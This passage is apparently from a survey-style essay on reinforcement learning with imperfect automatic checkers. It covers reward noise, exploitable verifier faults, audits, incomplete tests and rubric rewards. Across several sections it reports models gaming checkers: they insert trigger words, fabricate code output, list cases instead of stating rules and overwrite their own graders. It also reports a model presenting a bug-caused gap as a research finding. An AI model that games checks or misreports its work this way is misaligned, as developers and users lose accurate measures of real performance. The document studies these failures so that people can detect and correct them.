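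Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) offers a plausible reason. It found that models tolerate bad rewards on tasks that already suit them, such as mathematics for the Qwen models, but that the same rewards fail to help on tasks that don't, such as mathematics for Llama-3.1-8B. A model's tolerance of errors on a task that already suits it is therefore weak evidence that it would tolerate them on a task it really has to learn.

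How the errors fall within a group also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP. When they reversed the verdicts for whole groups at a time, average reward late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean run at rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but fell substantially at 40%. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the margins of error are wide. At 20% noise, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

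Reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual attempts did more damage than reversing all the verdicts in 10% of groups. The best score was 0.864 with individual reversals, 0.891 with group reversals and 0.900 in the clean run. Reversing a whole group exactly reverses its advantages, so if this happens to a share f of groups, the average signal is 1 − 2f times the clean one, which is J again. A group of 8 failures should provide no signal, and it still provides none when all 8 verdicts flip, because the rewards remain identical. But if only one flips, the false pass gets an advantage of +2.65 and the update strongly reinforces a wrong attempt. When 10% of individual verdicts are reversed, at least one flips in 57% of groups of 8.

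### Models that improve under random rewards

In 2025, *Spurious Rewards* reported that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A checker that gives rewards at random has a J of zero, so training against it should have had no effect.

It attributes this to the limit that GRPO places on each update. Limiting growth in probability to 20% restrains a rare token, but a token with a probability of 0.9 can't grow that much anyway. Updates that ought to cancel out can then favour whatever the model already does most. For Qwen2.5-Math, this included reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help it with mathematics. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

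Wu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026), suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that the update limit's effect is too small to matter and reports gains in other families of models. The cause is still in dispute, but whichever explanation is right, a rising score on an old benchmark is poor evidence that the rewards were good.

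### Errors that a policy can exploit

A checker's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the attempt is right. Most real errors are systematic, meaning they also depend on some other feature of the attempt, such as its format or a particular word, which a policy can learn to produce or avoid. A systematic error is exploitable if the feature makes the checker accept wrong attempts and the policy produces it often enough for training to reinforce it.

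In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built faults into an exact checker to see how they affected training. The task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each training run had 500 updates, with 256 attempts per update. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the problems and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
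|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

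The model trained with the "Certainly" fault learned to begin with that word and then work through the sum, mostly correctly. Soon nearly every attempt contained the word and scored 1. The model stopped improving because the scores within each group of attempts no longer differed, which left it nothing to learn from.

The "python" fault did far more harm because the word came with code that the model couldn't run. The model wrote a few lines and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave about −33 instead of 79.637. These attempts earned full reward, so training replaced a working method with this one.

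In most cases, the outcome depended on how often the feature appeared before training and whether attempts containing it were better or worse than average. Egashira and colleagues measured the second factor by averaging the advantages a perfect checker would have given those attempts. They then trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases, with a checker that accepted anything containing the phrase. Four of them show the pattern.

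| Phrase | Attempts containing it at the start | Average true advantage | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two faults affected almost the same share of attempts, but one caused a plateau and the other a collapse. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the model learned to repeat the instructions without answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was rarer. Correct answers without the phrase also earned rewards, and the phrase disappeared before it could become dominant.

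A checker that starts with fewer false positives can still lead to worse training results. This happened when the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both, apparently because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

The same fault was harmless to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python" on these problems and so trained as if the checker were perfect. When the checker passed wrong answers containing the word only half the time, the base models did not exploit the fault, and training was close to normal.

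Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words that made the language detector fail. Both then got better at arithmetic. A policy can learn despite such a fault only if it can find a way around it. If a checker rejects every answer in a whole subject, the policy learns nothing in that subject.

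### Listing trains instead of finding the rule

The faults in those experiments were artificial. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies one that arises naturally. The model is given descriptions of trains, each labeled as going east or west, and has to state a rule that explains the difference. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that trains with a red car go east.

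The checker applies the proposed rule to the trains in the question and confirms that each comes out correctly. It also accepts answers such as "train 0 goes east", which contain no rule. GPT-5 mini sometimes gave lists of such statements. GPT-5 sometimes wrote what looked like a rule but amounted to a list of particular cars.

To catch these answers, Helff and colleagues give every train and car a new name and run the check again. A real rule still works, since red cars are still red, but a list fails because no train is called train 0 any more. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 gave one answer that passed the first check but failed the second, GPT-5 mini gave 59 at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-5 nano gave 184. Over all 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini gave no such answers at the low setting, 32 at the medium one and more than 80 at the high one. Older models such as GPT-4o gave none.

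The comparison between models is only suggestive, because OpenAI has not published how it trained its models, and two OLMo models trained with RLVR also produced no lists. The researchers also ran a more convincing controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that differed only in the checker. When the model was trained with the ordinary checker, its rewards from that checker and from the stricter renaming check rose together until about update 250. After that the ordinary reward kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and by update 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. No gap appeared when the model was trained with the renaming check.

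This is reward hacking against an automatic check rather than a learned reward model. The lists gave the model a way to earn reward on puzzles it couldn't solve, which would explain why the lists were concentrated among the hardest puzzles.

### How accepted errors multiply

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when accepted errors spread. They assume that the checker never rejects a right attempt, so every attempt is either right, wrong but accepted, or wrong and rejected. If p is the probability that the checker accepts an attempt, and q is the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, then the probability of a right attempt is p(1 − q).

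Training raises p, the share of attempts the checker accepts, but q, the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, can rise too. If p goes from 0.5 to 0.9 while q goes from 0.2 to 0.7, the average reward nearly doubles, but the probability of a right attempt, p(1 − q), falls from 0.40 to 0.27. In general, this probability falls whenever the loss from a rising q, p · dq/dt, exceeds the gain from a rising p, (1 − q) · dp/dt.

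To find out when q grows, they follow z, the logarithm of the ratio of accepted errors to right attempts. For each of the three kinds, let s be the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that kind more probable, with G for right attempts, H for accepted errors and N for rejected attempts. Then

dz/dt = p(1 − p) [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² ]

The second term, the *hack bias*, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted attempts, so training pushes harder towards them as that share grows. The first term, which the paper calls *leakage*, can have either sign. It is positive if changes that favour right attempts over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over right attempts. For instance, learning to write code that doesn't crash might help a model write correct solutions, but help it even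 more to write programs that store the expected test outputs.

The simplest case has one possible response of each kind, each with its own adjustable score. Leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the share of errors grows only if more than half of the accepted attempts are wrong at the start. When responses share parameters, as they do in any language model, this threshold can be much lower. In one of the paper's simulations, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted attempts were wrong at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

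The reward does not push the model back toward right attempts, because wrong attempts that pass the checker also earn 1. As the pass rate p approaches 1, the updates shrink toward zero, whatever the mix of right and wrong attempts among those that pass.

### Why the training record cannot reveal them

Moya and colleagues prove that training data alone can't guarantee that a developer will spot errors the checker accepted, even if the data include every task, attempt, reward and update.

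An alarm that uses only the record of a training run can't reliably detect when the checker accepts wrong attempts. Suppose two runs start from the same model and make the same random choices, but every accepted attempt is right in the first run and some are wrong in the second. The initial attempts are identical, and the checker gives them the same verdicts because its verdicts don't depend on whether the attempts are really right. The updates are therefore the same, and so is every later step. Since the records are identical, the alarm must sound in both runs or in neither, so it either gives a false alarm in the first or misses the errors in the second.

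Knowing that some accepted attempts are wrong doesn't help identify them, because the record is consistent with any given accepted attempt being right or wrong. For the same reason, no adjustment is guaranteed to help. Making one group of accepted attempts less common helps if those attempts are wrong, but does harm if they are right.

The proof rules out a general statistical test that would find accepted errors from rewards and probabilities alone, whatever "right" means. People usually know something about what "right" means for a given task. Anyone who understands the train puzzle can see that a list isn't a rule, and the renaming check works because it uses that knowledge.

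### Correcting training with audits

The extra information can come from audits, which establish whether some of the accepted attempts are really right. Training the policy to avoid the errors that audits find can also make right attempts rarer, because the same parameters produce both right and wrong attempts.

Moya and colleagues therefore remove part of the push. If h is the probability of an accepted error, their correction to each update is

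u = −λ P ∇h

Here ∇h is the direction that increases h fastest, λ sets the strength of the correction, and P removes the part of it that would change how fast acceptance grows. Accepted attempts are either right or wrong, so if the correction reduces wrong ones by a percentage point without changing the total accepted, right ones must increase by a point.

They show that the share of errors after training for a time t is at most

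q(0) e^(−λκt) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

where D is the strongest push towards errors from ordinary training and κ is the least strength that the correction retains. The first part is what remains of the original errors, and it shrinks steadily. The second part approaches D/4λκ, so doubling the strength of the correction halves the eventual limit.

The guarantee holds only under demanding assumptions. The audits must cover every accepted error that the policy has any chance of producing, and their verdicts must be correct. Both right attempts and accepted errors must remain possible, and the correction must keep its strength as the policy changes. The checker must stay the same and never reject a right attempt. The guarantee also assumes exact, continuous updates, whereas real training takes finite steps based on samples.

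A test on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, relaxed some of these. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying it always earned the reward. After training with GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of attempts, but only 2.2% were right. With the correction, 97.2% were right when every accepted attempt was audited, and 95.2% were right when a random quarter were audited.

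The researchers had designed this task to invite one particular hack and had trained the model on examples of it beforehand, so it is a favourable case for a correction that has to recognise the hack. Auditing a quarter of the accepted attempts would also mean more than 600,000 audits in a run the size of R1-Zero's, if half the attempts were accepted. That is feasible if an audit means running a slower, more thorough test suite, but not if a person has to read each attempt. Auditing fewer attempts gives noisier corrections, and the paper doesn't establish how few would be enough.

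Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one for some of the updates. When they did this for one update in ten, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. With the "python" fault, one in ten only postponed the collapse, and preventing it took one in two. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so the models could learn only from the perfect one.

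### When an imperfect checker is good enough

The claim that an imperfect checker is good enough and the reports of collapse are about different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so no feature of a program could reliably earn undeserved reward. They note that their controlled errors do not represent a checker with a permanent blind spot. The "python" fault was such a blind spot, and it rewarded the same trick on every problem.

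Many real errors fall between the two. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that replaced correct answer keys with a model's own wrong answers. Average scores across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. In another experiment, MBPP's incomplete tests raised the reward during training by about 8 points, but performance on other problems hardly changed, and accepted wrong programs did not become more common over 800 updates. This is probably because each weak test suite accepts a different wrong program, so the model had no single trick to learn.

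A model that can alter its own tests can learn to pass them without solving the problems. In one experiment, Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that graded it, and it ended up doing so in 99.9% of its attempts while solving 1.2% of the problems. In a similar experiment, only two of eight models learned to tamper with the tests through reinforcement learning alone. When six models first imitated worked examples, 1.2% of which contained tampering, two of them began to tamper within 100 updates and their real performance collapsed.

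The model that listed trains showed no sign of exploiting the checker for its first 250 updates, so a shorter run would have made the checker look good enough. The checker's error rate before training doesn't show whether it is good enough either, since almost the same rate led to 68% success with one phrase and 2% with another. It is more useful to measure the error rate on the policy's latest attempts repeatedly during training, by rechecking a sample with a more exact method.

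The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no study of how checker errors affect the training of agents on long tasks, although audits of the checkers for such tasks have found many exploitable errors.

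## When the check captures only part of the goal

A checker can apply its criterion perfectly and still accept work nobody wants if the criterion leaves out part of the goal. OpenEnv's *Pelican SVG Environment* describes a drawing task whose checker has had this problem as well as ordinary errors. The model has to write code for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle, without seeing the result. One part of the checker measures the shapes, testing, for example, whether there are two wheels of similar size at the same height, whether something joins them and whether there is a rider.

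An early version of the program started its search for wheels from the largest round shape. If the rider was bigger than the wheels, the program counted the rider as a wheel and discarded the real ones. The maintainers fixed this error in applying the criterion. The corrected program gives full marks to two equal circles with a bar between them and a blob on top. It is applying the criterion correctly, since the drawing passes all seven measurements, but none of them checks for a bird.

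The two problems need different fixes. A slower, more exact check of the same criterion will expose the first. For the second, someone has to notice what the check leaves out and add it, because measuring the wheels more carefully will never reveal that the picture has no beak.

The maintainers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with only the shape measurements as its reward. In two runs, its average structural score on new drawings rose from 0.374 to 0.619 and 0.643. A separate judge model scored how well the pictures showed a pelican on a bicycle, and that average went from about 0.005 to 0.008 and 0.014. The model had learned to write valid drawing code and to arrange bicycle-like shapes, but not to draw a bird. The maintainers don't regard this as cheating, since the judge's score was not part of the reward.

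Adding the judge to the reward didn't help. In the one run that included it, the structural score ended at 0.321, within the range for the untrained model. The judge gave almost every drawing zero, so its score rarely distinguished one attempt from another. The maintainers also blame the reduced weight of the shape measurements, which fell from 100% to 35% of the reward. That explanation is doubtful for ordinary GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of shrinking all the rewards by the same factor.

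The judge gave a score above zero to 138 of 139 drawings by leading models, so a more capable model could probably learn something from the fuller criterion. A criterion that is closer to the goal can therefore still be useless for training a model that never meets that criterion.

### Why a complete criterion is hard to write

People leave out what they take for granted. Someone who asks an assistant to give Alice access to a calendar doesn't add that the assistant should leave everyone's meetings alone. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) includes a check for this kind of request. Alice should have "writer" access to Bob's project calendar, and the check passes only if exactly one database record makes her a writer or an owner of it.

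An agent that made Alice the owner would pass, although that gives her more power than requested. An agent that granted the right access and then deleted Bob's meetings would also pass, because the check covers only Alice's permission. The designer could add a test for each side effect they think of, or forbid every other change to the database. Forbidding every other change would catch the deleted meetings, but it might also reject an agent for a harmless change, such as an entry in an activity log.

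Aims can also conflict. Turing's sample reward gives 1 point for success and another 0.2 if the agent took fewer than five steps. Turing also found that agents often guess which calendar a person means, and recommends that they look it up and confirm it first. Each lookup uses a step, so the speed bonus can discourage this precaution. The bonus is 0.2 whether the agent is booking lunch, where a wrong guess matters little, or sharing a confidential calendar, where it matters a great deal.

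Some qualities are easy to recognise but hard to define. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, gives the example of documentation, the written explanation that accompanies a program. A developer can tell whether it is clear by reading it, but can't easily write a test for clarity.

Designers can avoid some of these difficulties by making the request more precise, but this may remove part of the job. For example, agents found the calendar tasks that the Agentic AI Foundation cited much easier with exact identifiers than with ordinary descriptions. In Turing's own account, the success rates were 89% with identifiers and 41% with descriptions, both for a single request to give Alice access to Bob's project calendar. The same database check can score both versions, but agents given the precise version don't have to work out which of Bob's calendars the person means. Agents that did have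 to work this out sometimes took the first match or invented an identifier.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

Software projects offer a good way to measure what a check leaves out, because their maintainers already decide which changes to accept. METR's August 2025 study used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests, which the projects' developers had written. Its changes passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of the changes and judged that none could be added to the project without substantial further work.

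| Problem found by the reviewers | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Changes that passed the tests usually had a working core, but they had the other problems about as often as changes that failed did. The percentages are very rough because only four changes passed. METR estimated that fixing a passing change would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers took to do a task from scratch.

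A change has to meet every requirement at once, which is much harder than meeting any one of them. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of five requirements, it would meet all five only 33% of the time.

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. Five models wrote the changes, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each one.

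Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

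Dividing by 0.68 assumes that disagreement between maintainers affects AI-written and human-written changes in the same proportion, which may be wrong. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being ready. Human-written changes averaged about 90%, so many of the rejected ones probably needed only small corrections. METR then counted a change as a success if it passed the tests and was rated more than 80% ready. By this measure, the models still scored roughly half what they did on the tests alone, so objections to minor details can't explain most of the gap.

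The maintainers rejected some changes mainly because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some because they broke other code, and some because they didn't solve the original problem. A better test suite might have caught the last two kinds of fault, but the tests were never meant to measure code quality.

Test scores can rise with little gain in usable work. Maintainers accepted nearly the same share of changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. The main difference was that more of Opus 4's changes passed the tests and were rejected only for poor code quality. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

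METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to the maintainers' comments, whereas human developers usually revise after a review. The human-written changes in the comparison were the final versions that projects had accepted. METR did favour the agents in one respect by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. All five models are more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence of how often maintainers would accept changes from today's models.

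### Tests that don't match the task

The March study examined a sample of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only one task. This problem has been much worse in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer programming tasks that OpenAI had previously recommended. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit in which an automatic filter marked 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed serious faults in 200 of them, while human engineers, working five to a task, found 249 faulty tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

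The tests often required something that the task description didn't mention. For example, if a task asks for a function that reads dates and the hidden tests call parse_date, a model that writes a correct function called read_date will fail. The tests came from real projects, whose developers had written them to confirm one particular change and had no reason to make them accept every other valid solution. Some descriptions even suggested behaviour that the tests rejected.

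Other tests covered too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers gave this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' review put it at 4.1%. This was the largest difference between the two reviews, so an AI-assisted audit may underestimate how much tests leave out.

Before the audit, leading models' scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of the top score must have come from broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of these passes. A model might also work out an unstated detail from the surrounding code, or remember the original solution from its training data. A pass on such a task is therefore poor evidence that the model did what the description specified. When developers train models on such tasks, the reward may favour one programmer's choices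 over equally good alternatives.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The two kinds of fault are unusually easy to tell apart in formal mathematics. Lean reliably checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement expresses the intended problem.

If the task is to find the sum of all primes less than 20, a translator might give Lean the statement "the sum of the primes less than 20 is 77". The statement already contains the answer, so even a flawless proof of it skips the whole task, which was to find that answer. Similarly, a problem that asks for the largest number with some property could be translated into a statement that 12 has the property, which leaves out the hard part of showing that no larger number has it. If the translator accidentally includes two contradictory assumptions, every conclusion follows from them, and the proof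 can be very short.

Notation can also mislead. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is therefore false for these numbers, although it is true for ordinary subtraction. A translator who chooses the wrong type of number can make a problem easier, harder or impossible, even though the formula looks the same as in a textbook.

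Mistranslated problems did little harm when AlphaProof used them for practice, but the translation has to be right for a benchmark score or an open problem. People can check the translation without reading the proof. OpenAI's proof of VP ≠ VNP is about 440,000 lines of Lean, but a mathematician only has to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on to know what it proves. This still takes expertise, but far less work than checking the argument by hand.

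### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Few jobs have a criterion that anyone could state as precisely as a theorem. Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results against the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, and the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

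One mistake would have been hard to catch automatically. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. The code had run and the answers really were missing, so a checker that compared the report with the experiment's records could have approved it even though the interpretation was wrong.

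In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. Models generally did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the standards they met may have been the easier ones.

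*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Benchmarks can rank models without showing whether any of them is good enough for a particular job.

Tests of realistic work also have limits, because the results depend on which work the testers choose. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law and finance, but found it weak at software engineering. Epoch's tasks come from one organisation, and there are so few of them that a handful of grades can move an average considerably.

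### What a right answer leaves untested

An answer key also doesn't check the reasoning behind an answer. This doesn't matter to someone who wants only the answer, but a tax adviser's client or a mathematics student may need working they can follow. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on final answers also improves the reasoning.

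Their first measure is how much the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability p_k that it gives the same answer as before. If the full reasoning has T tokens, the score is

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where the sum runs over every cut-off point and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. If the model was already sure of its answer before it began to reason, p_k hardly changes and the score is close to zero.

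The second measure is whether the reasoning is enough for someone else to reach the answer. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the reasoning and show the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. If that model gives the same answer both times, the reasoning counts as sufficient.

In one study, Qwen2.5-3B trained on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward for the final answer only. The answer came to depend less on the reasoning for 19 kinds of puzzle, and the reasoning became less sufficient for reaching the answer for 17. By the end of training, 18 kinds scored below 0.1 on CIR, the measure of how much the answer depends on the reasoning, which suggests that the model had largely settled on its answer before writing any reasoning. On puzzles that scored low on both dependence and sufficiency, a model trained to answer directly did about as well.

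Both measures did rise reliably on puzzles where training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, for example, the model learned to calculate slopes and intersections that led to the answer. On puzzles about rearranging a matrix, however, it got more answers right while its written reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Rewarding the answer may improve the reasoning when the model needs that reasoning to get the answer right. The experiments used small models and mostly short puzzles, so they don't show how heavily larger models depend on their reasoning in long tasks.

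### Whether richer tests and revision close the gap

The same paper gives some evidence that incomplete checks are a temporary problem. When Yu and colleagues added their two measures to the reward, the reasoning improved on both and accuracy was as high as with ordinary training. Once a missing quality can be measured, training can often include it. Several of the faults in METR's 2025 study look suitable for this, since ordinary programs already detect formatting errors and list the lines of code that no test has run.

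Each new measure can also be incomplete. A test can run every line of a program without checking that the results are right. Yu and colleagues say that reasoning can count as sufficient even if it leaves out necessary steps. A program can confirm that documentation exists, but a person or another model, perhaps using a rubric, has to judge whether it helps the reader. Adding requirements also brings back the problem OpenAI found, where tests reject good work over details nobody asked for.

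The case for revision is stronger. METR expects better prompts and feedback to fix many of the problems its reviewers found, and 26 minutes of repairs is much less than 1.3 hours of work. Often a maintainer might only need to write "please follow our naming scheme". But that comment adds a requirement the tests left out, and if every change needs such a comment, a person is still checking every attempt. Projects can reduce this work by turning recurring comments into written instructions or new tests, but they can't do so in advance for objections that apply to only one change.

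METR's results don't settle whether the gap is closing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that led the field when released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap could be growing or shrinking. Claude Sonnet 4.5's better code quality shows that models can improve in ways the benchmark's tests don't measure, though METR's study can't identify the cause. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

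METR suggests that a future study compare how long agents and people take to produce a finished change. To test whether revision makes up for incomplete checks, such a study would also have to count the time reviewers spend on each round of comments.

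## Tasks without an answer key

Tests can show whether a program works, even if they overlook code quality, but no such test exists for medical advice, a short story or a research plan. To train a model on such work, developers need something else that a computer can turn into a reward. They have tried written criteria, reference answers, the model's own most common answer and outcomes that arrive later.

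### From a rubric to a reward

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good response, usually with a weight for each. A *judge*, meaning a language model used as a checker, reads the question, the attempt and the criteria, and decides whether the attempt meets each one. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that it meets:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the attempt meets it and 0 if not. With an answer key as the only criterion, this is ordinary RLVR.

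*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula multiplies his base deficit (a measure of the acidity) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer is to start with only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

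The table applies their rubric, with the weights they used in training, to two invented answers. Answer A does the calculation and recommends the full 780. Answer B recommends 150 and explains the risk, but shows no working.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
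| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Says that the base deficit calls for caution | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 2.4 / 5.3 = 0.45 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

The rewards are almost equal, although answer A recommends five times the safe dose. This does little harm if the group also contains a complete answer, which scores 1, because the group's mean is then 0.65 and GRPO makes both A and B less likely. But while complete answers are rare, GRPO gives the dangerous answer almost as much credit as the safe one.

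The result also depends on how the judge reads each criterion. The full text of the fourth criterion requires the answer to also cover the safer dose, so a strict judge would fail answer A on it and cut the reward to 0.32. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase warnings as the behaviour they want, but the last criterion in their printed example describes the fault ("Does not mention the risks") and has a weight of −1. If a judge applied that wording literally with the positive weight used in training, A would get 0.62 and B 0.32.

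Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked best overall, though a single rating makes it harder to see why an answer scored as it did.

### Training on rubrics

In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Every model in the table except the first was trained with GRPO.

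| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Breaking the judgement into criteria raised the score from 23.9% to 32.0%, even without a reference answer. Rubrics based on reference answers did better, so expert knowledge remained useful. The exact weights given to the criteria seem to matter less. In a separate comparison, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Using one generic list of criteria for every question did worse than using a separate rubric for each.

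GPT-4o-mini graded both the training attempts and the test, so some of the improvement may reflect its particular grading biases. The science results avoid this problem because they come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with an answer key. Gunjal and colleagues trained another model on rubrics for about 20,000 science questions, and it scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms, than a model trained on the judge's rating alone.

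Gupta and Joshi describe another, less encouraging experiment in their survey. When a weak judge scored medical answers during training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge prevented this. But when other judges compared the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model met more of the criteria but apparently gave worse answers overall, which suggests that the rubric was incomplete.

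### How often judges are wrong

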